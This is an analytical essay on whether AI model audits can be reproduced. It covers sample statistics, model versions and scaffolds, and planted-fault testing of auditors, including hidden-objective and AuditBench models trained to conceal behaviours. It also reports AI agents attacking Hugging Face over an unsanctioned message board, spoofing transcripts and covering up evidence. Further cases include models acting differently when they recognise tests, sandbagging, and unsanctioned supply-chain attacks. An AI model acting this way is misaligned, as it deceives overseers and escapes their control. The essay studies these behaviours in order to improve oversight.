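The paroxetine that patients took in 1994 was chemically the same as the paroxetine sold in 2015, so a re-analysis two decades late could still change what doctors prescribed. That re-analysis took 27 months from the first request to GSK. AI companies may update a model about once a month, so a re-analysis that slow would describe a model few people still used. It would be more useful as a check on the auditor. If a second team found in 2028 that METR had misread its evidence in 2026, readers would know to be more careful with METR's latest report, whichever model it covered.

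Registered audit plans would also become outdated quickly. A trial's protocol can remain valid for five years because the drug doesn't change, but an AI company might replace the model named in an audit plan before testing begins. The auditor would then have to register an amendment and explain it, which is routine in medicine but would happen far more often with AI.

Confidentiality is the harder problem. The main secret in a patient's file is the patient's identity, and removing names and dates largely protects it. None of the researchers who refused Naudet and colleagues' requests gave privacy as the reason. An AI company's evidence can't be anonymized like this, because the secret may be the training method itself. Drug companies also have patents, so a rival that reads their trial data still can't sell the drug. AI companies rely much more on secrecy, and a competitor that read Anthropic's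 redacted pages could immediately use a good idea from them.

A locked room stops people from taking files out, but they will remember what they read, and a rival AI company may hire them. The room's operator could impose a cooling-off period before they take such a job, but that would shrink an already small pool of qualified readers.

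## Whether a second team can reproduce an audit finding

A finding is reproducible if a second team, using the same materials and method, would reach it too. Re-reading the first team's records can reveal a miscounted score or a weak argument, but the second team has to do the audit again to learn anything about tests the first team never ran. EconoTimes reports that when Anthropic let METR's staff into its offices, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise mattered alongside access.

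How hard an audit is to repeat depends a great deal on whether the auditor found something or found nothing.

### Finding a fault and finding none

If an auditor reports that a model can break into a web server and hands over the working exploit, anyone with a copy of the server's software can test it. The result doesn't depend on how many attempts failed first or who paid for them. A transcript of a model misbehaving is nearly as strong evidence, provided it is genuine.

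The account of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well supported because Hugging Face had its own records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a forensic analysis in which Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI also investigated, and the security firm CrowdStrike validated its key findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR staff and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research also worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents meant to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined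 the attack.

Three organisations agree that the attack happened, but accounts of the motive differ. The Decoder reports that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. According to noze, METR's explanation is that they wanted to understand how the scoring program for that test, ExploitGym, worked. Both could be true, and a second team would have to go back to the transcripts to decide. However, noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, and a second team given the same files would receive those too. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

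The second team couldn't easily rerun the agents either. OpenAI says the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype it never intended to release.

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect records, because two careful teams could accept the same transcript as accurate and still rate the incident differently. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), for example, rates incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what it did to avoid detection.

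A report that an auditor found no sabotage is harder to check, because there is nothing to hand over. Its value depends on how hard the auditor looked. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 independently chosen sessions and finds no sabotage in any of them. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

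The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. For any reasonably large sample, three divided by the sample size closely approximates this limit. If the company runs a million sessions a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. The auditor would need about three million clean sessions to lower the limit to one in a million.

The 0.3% limit is too low if the sessions resemble one another. Suppose the auditor ran 50 different tasks 20 times each, for 1,000 sessions. If the model always behaves the same way on a given task, the auditor has only 50 independent samples, and the limit rises to nearly 6%. The auditor may also miss some sabotage. If it would recognise only 60% of cases, the original 0.3% limit becomes 0.5%.

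### When two auditors' scores disagree

Suppose one auditor scores a model at 40% on 100 hacking tasks, and a second auditor scores it at 50% on another 100 of the same kind. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by luck, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07

The gap of 10 percentage points is only about 1.4 standard errors. If both auditors were measuring the same ability, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from roughly −4 to +24 points, so the second auditor has no good grounds to say the first was wrong. With about 400 tasks each, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points.

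Two auditors could learn much more from 100 tasks if both used the same tasks and published the result of each. Suppose the model solved the same 40 tasks for both auditors and ten more for the second. If there were no real difference between the audits, each of those ten disagreements could have gone either way, and the chance of all ten going the same way is 1 in 512. If instead the model solved 25 tasks only for the second auditor and 15 only for the first, the totals could still be 40 and 50, but chance could easily explain the difference. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell which case occurred.

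### What has to stay the same

When two results really do differ, one auditor may have made a mistake, or the two may have tested slightly different things. A second team has to match at least six conditions:

- The model version. In spring 2026 two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went by the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the early one was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the later one was much better at building exploits.
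- The prompts. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes in formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, could move a small model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Today's models are probably steadier, though Transluce's finding that models respond to who seems to be asking is only a few months old.
- The tools. An AI agent works through a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and keeps track of its progress. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that changing the scaffold made up to an 11% difference to GPT-5's score on a coding test, and up to 15% for a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.
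- The computing budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models got up to 59% further through simulated cyberattacks when it raised their limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million. It therefore states a limit with its forecasts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes its estimate that the length of cyber task models can reliably complete has doubled every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit".
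- The scoring. Some tests count only a model's first attempt, while OpenAI's capture-the-flag test, in which a model hunts for hidden strings in a computer system, allows 12. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 10% under the first rule and 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% under the second.
- The sampling, meaning which tasks the auditor used and how many times it ran them. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments in one public hacking test, CVE-Bench. In an AISI comparison, some models had ten runs at up to 100 million tokens each, while others had 15 runs at up to 10 million and only five that went further, according to AISI.

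A score also depends on whether the auditor counts tasks that no model could complete. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, and a model succeeds by using one to run code of its choice on the target. The test's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. A model that exploited 300 of them would score 33% if the auditor counted every flaw, and 51% if the auditor counted only the exploitable ones, assuming they make up 65% of the total. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared one auditor's 33% with another's 51% would wrongly conclude that the auditors disagreed about what the model can do.

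AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is "precise or stable enough". This saves money, but to reproduce the result, a second team needs to know the stopping rule as well as the number of runs, because stopping at a convenient moment can bias a score.

In November 2024 the national AI institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tried to match these conditions in a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The test covered academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Even though the model was public and the institutes wanted to agree, they found that slight differences in method, and in settings such as the one controlling how randomly a model picks its words, could change the results significantly.

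A second exercise, led by Singapore in early 2025, involved institutes and officials from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested the safeguards of two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. Results differed between languages partly because the safeguards were weaker in some of them, and partly because of problems with the testing. A literal translation could miss how people in a country would phrase a harmful request, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the grades a language model gave the answers. The participants concluded that they needed better translations, more thorough checks on the grading prompts and clearer instructions for the human reviewers. In a third exercise, on AI agents, published in July 2025, they focused more on problems of method than on the scores.

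An auditor of a closed model faces the same problems, but it usually can't share its materials with eight other institutes and ask why their numbers differed.

### When a model recognises the test

Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't remove an error that every team shares. Suppose a model sabotages 2% of its real tasks but only 0.1% of those it takes for tests. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 37% chance of seeing no sabotage. If ten more teams ran 100,000 tests between them, they would find about 100 cases and agree on a rate of about 0.1%. The rate on real tasks would still be 20 times higher, and the teams' agreement would make the wrong figure look well established.

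A model can also treat two auditors differently. Krywko writes that in Transluce's study, models reasoned longer and more critically for users who seemed to work at an AI lab. An auditor using a company account might therefore get different answers than one who signed up as an ordinary customer, and even a small difference could hide a rare failure.

Cotra points out that companies report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game these tests. If it did, a second team that reran the same test would get the same inflated score.

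Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, for example from logs of its everyday work. Steinhardt of Transluce is less convinced, because sampling real use doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Logs are better for estimating how often a known kind of misbehaviour occurs, but a test is the only way to see how a model would act in a situation that hasn't come up yet. A second team checking a finding that a model doesn't misbehave would often do better to look at a different kind of evidence than to repeat the first team's test exactly.

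Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) A model that suspects it is in a simulation might be more reckless because it thinks nothing real is at stake. A second team could confirm the rate of attacks by rerunning the simulations, but would learn little about the rate elsewhere.

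### An error that AISI disclosed

On 1 December 2026, AISI published unusually useful detail on the results of Zero Energy, a cyber test in which a model has to attack a simulated company network without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one had no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models in the title broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

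AISI made a setup mistake that let the models start with more access to the company's internal systems than it intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login credentials, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. AISI disclosed the error and will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

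If AISI had not disclosed its setup error, a second team might have set the network up correctly, recorded fewer break-ins and concluded that AISI's result was false. Because AISI disclosed the error, readers know that the test mainly measured what the models could do once they were partly inside the network. The comparison between the three models still holds if the error gave them all the same advantage.

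AISI also disclosed other limits of the test. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. An unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, so AISI reported that model's results out of 11. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI ran its GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, using a version from before the model's release. In the two-sentence abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that the models' cyber safeguards were off.

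GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would get the same result in about one series out of 20. This uncertainty matters little here because a 78% success rate would be enough for a hacker.

The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra with different tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware:

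| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In one way this is better support than an exact rerun of AISI's test, because Irregular's tests can't contain AISI's set-up error. But it confirms only that the newer model is much stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on AISI's network but solved about one in seven of Irregular's easy challenges, so the two auditors would describe its abilities differently. Irregular's difficulty labels may also be unreliable, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

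### What a repetition costs

A team with the right access could repeat all 23 successful runs of AISI's test for about $7,000 of model usage, since a typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The network would be the larger expense, because AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it. The second team would also need OpenAI to supply the models without their cyber safeguards.

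An investigation like METR's at OpenAI costs far more. METR disclosed in October 2026 that its six days of work on the Hugging Face incident involved about $400,000 of model usage. It estimated that a rigorous two-month study would cost over $10 million. Two months at the same daily rate would cost about $4 million, so METR evidently meant a more intensive study as well as a longer one.

Few auditors could pay for that. METR, among the best funded, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and a single study of this kind would use up a seventh of it. For a university group, even the six-day version could cost more than a research grant.

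AI companies can reduce the cost of audits by donating model usage, as some already do for METR. But a team that wanted to check METR's findings about OpenAI would then have to ask OpenAI for several hundred thousand dollars' worth of free usage. OpenAI would have much more reason to agree if the findings were damaging and the second team might overturn them than if they were favourable. Public funding would avoid this problem, as would repeating only a small part of the audit, such as one disputed conclusion and the transcripts behind it. However, a partial repeat would not reveal what both teams had failed to look for.

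### Mythos Preview, seen from outside

Most people who doubt an audit can't repeat it and must rely on what others publish. Claude Mythos Preview shows how much they can learn this way. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, but gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played in finding the flaws. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside testing suggested a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as powerful as Mythos.

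In June Epoch AI combined all the public results it could find, from about 15 hacking tests, into a single index. Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of the tests, and outsiders such as AISI ran others. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The ordinary GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview was therefore almost certainly ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because the intervals overlap.

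Epoch AI could also explain why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, and several tests were so easy that neither model had much room to score higher. Neither group of testers had necessarily made a mistake.

Missing details limited Epoch AI's analysis in small, avoidable ways. ExploitBench had published full runs for every other model Epoch AI used, but only average results for the April version of Mythos Preview, the version in dispute. AISI reported that this version had completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. But AISI didn't give the average number of steps completed, so Epoch AI had to leave the result out. Epoch AI also had to read other scores off published charts, and it couldn't confirm how the security company XBOW had run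 its test.

Public evidence did not settle whether Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also offered up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a widely used piece of software that AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

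The obvious experiment is to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same code, then count the real flaws each finds. An auditor with access to Mythos Preview could have run it, but outsiders could have run only the half with the older model.

### What a repeatable report contains

An audit report that a second team could repeat would include:

- the exact claim, the date, and the model version, including which safeguards were on;
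- the prompts, tools, test environment and settings, or the name of whoever holds them if they are too dangerous to publish;
- the limits on tokens, time and money for each attempt;
- the result of every attempt on every task, including crashes, along with the rule for when to stop;
- the scoring rules, and how often human reviewers disagreed with any AI model that did the scoring;
- for a finding of absence, the number of independent samples, the highest rate they leave possible, and the share of known cases that the auditor's method catches;
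- any sign that the model recognised the test, and what the auditor did to look for such signs;
- set-up errors, abandoned checks and changes of plan;
- what the company removed, and whether any conclusion depends on it.

METR already opens some of its reports, including the *Frontier Risk Report*, with a statement on the last point.

Most of the list would add little to the cost of an audit, since auditors need the same information to check their own work. The prompts are the hardest part to publish, because a prompt that gets a model to reveal a dangerous ability could help an attacker, and a company could train its next model on it. Auditors could keep these prompts in a secure re-analysis room. The second team also has to know that the company has given it the same version of the model, which a version number in a report can't prove.

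## Testing auditors with planted faults and rival teams

People who can't repeat an audit can still test the auditor. They can give the auditor a model with a defect they already know about, called a planted fault, and see whether the auditor finds it. They can also have people who expect opposite answers work on the same question.

### Samples with known answers

A doctor reading a blood result can't tell from the number whether the laboratory made a mistake. US law therefore requires laboratories that run all but the simplest tests to take part in proficiency testing. Three times a year, an approved organisation typically sends the laboratory five samples whose contents the organisation already knows, and the laboratory reports what it finds. For most tests the laboratory must get at least four of the five right, and for blood groups all five. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out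 of three, regulators can stop it from offering that test.

The rounds have to be frequent because five samples reveal little. A laboratory that gets only 70% of samples right passes a round with a probability of

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.53

but it has only about a 15% chance of passing three in a row.

Staff know that these samples are a test, so the rules require them to handle the samples like any patient's and forbid them to compare answers with another laboratory before the deadline. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone described a blind test by the US Centers for Disease Control, in which thirteen laboratories that screened urine for drugs received samples disguised as ordinary patients'. The share of cocaine samples that a laboratory missed ranged from none to all. Laboratories generally did better on samples they knew were tests.

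### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, set a similar test for AI auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please its reward model, the program that grades answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as for chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to act on 47 of them. The model also began to act on the other five, so it had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing the reward model as well as the specific habits. They also trained it to hide this aim when questioned.

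Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, wrote prompts to get past the concealment, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

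A team might learn from queries that the model puts chocolate in strange places, but not why. The training documents, which the fourth team couldn't read, explained how the model's habits were connected. Still, only one team worked under that restriction, so its failure could partly reflect its members' skill or luck.

Auditors have failed other tests of this kind. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that in one, black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

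### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A test with human auditors is hard to repeat because they can't retake it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and faking solutions to programming problems. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two methods of planting it and two methods of training the model not to confess.

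The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
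| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. With the honesty tool, models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Agents with Petri's summaries put questions to the model roughly a third as often as agents without them.

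How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and with these models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

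Tools that read or alter a model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools, which seems to conflict with the experiment by Marks and colleagues. But those prompting tools need control over the conversation's format, which an ordinary customer may not have. The agent also couldn't search the training data, while the three winning teams could. Together, the two studies support giving auditors training records and flexible access to the model, but they give weaker support to the idea that seeing a model's internals is enough.

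An auditor can also have the right evidence and miss its meaning. In the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check whether the model was writing its answers to fit the tests. A human auditor could make the same mistake when reading the log of a model rewriting a failing test.

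### What a detection rate would add to a report

A published detection rate would help readers judge how much a clean audit report lowers the chance of a serious fault. Suppose, as before, that a fifth of models have a serious fault, and that the auditor reports every fault it finds and raises no false alarms. If the auditor detects 58% of faults, the best overall rate in AuditBench, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 10%. If it detects 22%, the average for the hardest models, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 16%.

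The report would also have to include the number of planted faults used to calculate the rate. An auditor that found eight out of ten has a measured rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. The chance that a fault remains after a clean report from that auditor could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

AuditBench does not penalise false alarms, since an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Suppose an auditor flags 58% of 200 faulty models but also 20% of 800 sound ones. Only 116 of its 276 alarms would be right. A fair test therefore has to include models with no planted faults, and the auditor shouldn't know how many.

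Even then, the test would measure whether an auditor finds faults but not whether it would report them, which is the other half of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. An auditor loses no client or access by reporting a planted fault, so it could score 95% and still keep quiet about a real fault at a company it depends on.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of auditors' work. Planted faults would suit these assessments well, but the examiner would need new faults each time. The AuditBench models are public, so an auditor can learn to find the 14 behaviours planted in them without getting better at finding anything else.

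### Why planted faults may be easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than real ones. They planted each behaviour with short, narrow extra training, which other researchers have found leaves clear traces inside a model. A fault that develops gradually over months of ordinary training may leave no such traces, and no set of documents describes it.

The auditor in such a test also knows that there is something to find. In a real audit, it may find nothing for weeks and reasonably begin to think the model is sound. An examiner can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and the worst fault in a new model may be one that nobody has imagined.

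Suppose 20% of models have a fault, and an auditor catches 80% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones. A model that passes the audit still has about a 13% chance of having a fault, when the published 80% rate would suggest 5%. Nobody knows the real ratio between the two detection rates, but the rate for planted faults is probably an upper limit on the rate for natural ones. It is more useful for comparing auditors, because one that misses easy faults is unlikely to do better on hard ones.

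Blind tests would be more realistic. An inspector could arrange for a company to slip a doctored checkpoint or a false log entry into a real audit. Airports do something similar with software that adds the image of a gun to an X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. The inspector would need to tell the auditor just as promptly, or the auditor might publish the planted fault as real. The auditor might also dismiss a real fault as another test, and the company would get practice at hiding things from its auditor.

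### How opponents can work together

Planted faults don't help with questions nobody knows the answer to, such as how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. For these, it may be better to involve someone who expects the auditor to be wrong.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed a way of doing this called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman says it grew out of a dispute about attention with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. Each designed experiments that the other accepted beforehand as a fair test, but whenever a result went against one of them, that person quickly found a reason to dismiss it.

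The rules that Kahneman and two colleagues later published allow for this:

- Both sides choose an arbiter they trust, who keeps a record of what each side predicted.
- Both accept in advance that the first study won't settle the matter.
- Each side may then propose one more experiment.
- The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) worked this way on a famous error in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. One group estimated how many of 100 women like her were bank tellers, and another estimated how many were bank tellers and feminists. The second number was often higher, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance.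 Hertwig thought some people took "and" to mean everyone in either group, and that the clearer phrase "and are feminists" would remove the error.

Hertwig and Kahneman tested that phrase with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The average estimates were 25 bank tellers and 40 who "are bank tellers and are feminists", so the error remained. Hertwig then proposed leaving out an extra question about another job, and the estimates became 21 and 22. Kahneman's follow-up added several extra questions, and the error returned, with estimates of 14 and 23. Neither had expected the extra questions to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only part of the explanation, and Kahneman accepted that people don't always judge by resemblance.

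Kahneman believes that researchers unknowingly choose experiments likely to support their own views, and that an opponent pushes for ones likely to prove them wrong. An auditor's choice of tests can be biased in the same way, and the auditor won't notice the bias by checking its own calculations.

### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that the brain does this by broadcasting information widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the process. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network's power to influence itself and places it mainly towards the back of the brain.

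*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how supporters of both theories agreed on predictions with a neutral group and registered what would count as a pass or a failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. They showed faces, objects and symbols to 256 people for up to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity in one of three ways. For two of these, they used a third of the data to settle their methods and ran the final tests on the rest.

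Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. In the planned analysis, none of 655 electrodes in that region showed both. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did. It also predicted sustained synchronisation there, which did not appear.

Both theories failed on something important, but the paper declares no winner, and each camp wrote its own interpretation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data. Readers can at least compare these interpretations with what each camp had predicted.

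Agreeing on a test can also weaken it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that researchers looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing something peripheral. An AI company and its critics could likewise agree on a test because neither has much to lose from it.

### How little people change their minds

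*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on the dangers of AI. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were forecasters with excellent records. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

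| Median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change in the worried group had little to do with the debate. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a separate analysis of the debate over AI risk, concludes that the two sides differ mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morals.

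One of the best questions the groups found was whether the auditor METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that an AI model could survive on its own and resist attempts to shut it down. The groups expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points between them by only about 1.2 points, so they would still have disagreed widely even if both trusted the finding.

People who finish adversarial collaborations are somewhat more positive about them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports survey responses from 29 participants in 13 projects. About a third said beliefs had changed, and about a quarter said none had. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look more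 successful than it is.

Agreement between the opponents matters less in an audit. Even if they disagree, outsiders who can't see the evidence would learn that a hostile expert had seen it, which tests that expert had asked for, and what both sides had expected to find.

### Rivals inside an audit

The simplest way to bring rivals into an AI audit is to give several auditors the same question, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter suggests. In an experiment published in 2018, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. If only one team had done the analysis, readers would have seen one confident answer. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also varied widely with its assumptions, so a second team with the same data could easily have published a different headline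 figure.

Auditors working together could publish dissents, as judges do. METR said most of its team agreed with the figure of about two. A dissent might have given the others' figure and the assumption behind it without revealing trade secrets, though Anthropic could still have redacted some of it.

Critics could also name two sceptics to join the audit, one chosen by people who think METR is too quick to see danger and the other by people who think it is too close to the companies. Both would sign the same confidentiality agreement as METR's staff. Before seeing the data, everyone would write down their estimates and agree on the main analysis, such as how to scale task difficulty. Afterwards each could ask for one more analysis, as in Kahneman's rules. The company could fairly refuse a sceptic who worked for a competitor, but a general right to refuse would let it choose its own critics.

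### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic audited each other in summer 2025 by running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their findings that August. According to OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface.

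The Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's trained refusals. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found none of OpenAI's models seriously misaligned. Anthropic judged o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

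The exchange showed that a rival will publish unflattering results and that its tests can add to a developer's own. Anthropic's tests included whistleblowing and other unusual situations that OpenAI had not prioritised.

It also showed that a company's tests can easily mislead when applied to another company's models. For one test, OpenAI reused conversations that people had developed to break OpenAI's models, which may have made the test easier for Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

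Neither company let the other examine unreleased models or internal records. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so its rival's findings covered older models. A competitor has a motive to find faults, but two companies that test each other repeatedly also have a reason to be lenient.

### When two auditors count as two

Suppose two auditors each miss 30% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, they both miss the same fault only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But suppose that a fifth of faults are invisible to the methods both of them use, and that each auditor misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Together they miss

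0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

| Number of auditors | Missed by all, if errors are unrelated | Missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% |

If a fifth of models are faulty, a clean report from one such auditor leaves a 7% chance of a fault. A second clean report lowers this to about 2% if the auditors' errors are unrelated. If they share the blind spot, it lowers the chance only to 5%, and adding more auditors of the same kind would hardly reduce it further.

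Two of the AuditBench behaviours show the advantage of using different methods. With ordinary chat, the agent found a model's exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, the figures were 37 and 41. Averaged over the two behaviours, each method missed about 40%. If separate runs are independent, two runs with ordinary chat would both miss the behaviour about 27% of the time, compared with about 15% for one run with each method. The methods differ unusually strongly on these two behaviours, but a second auditor can evidently add a lot without being better than the first.

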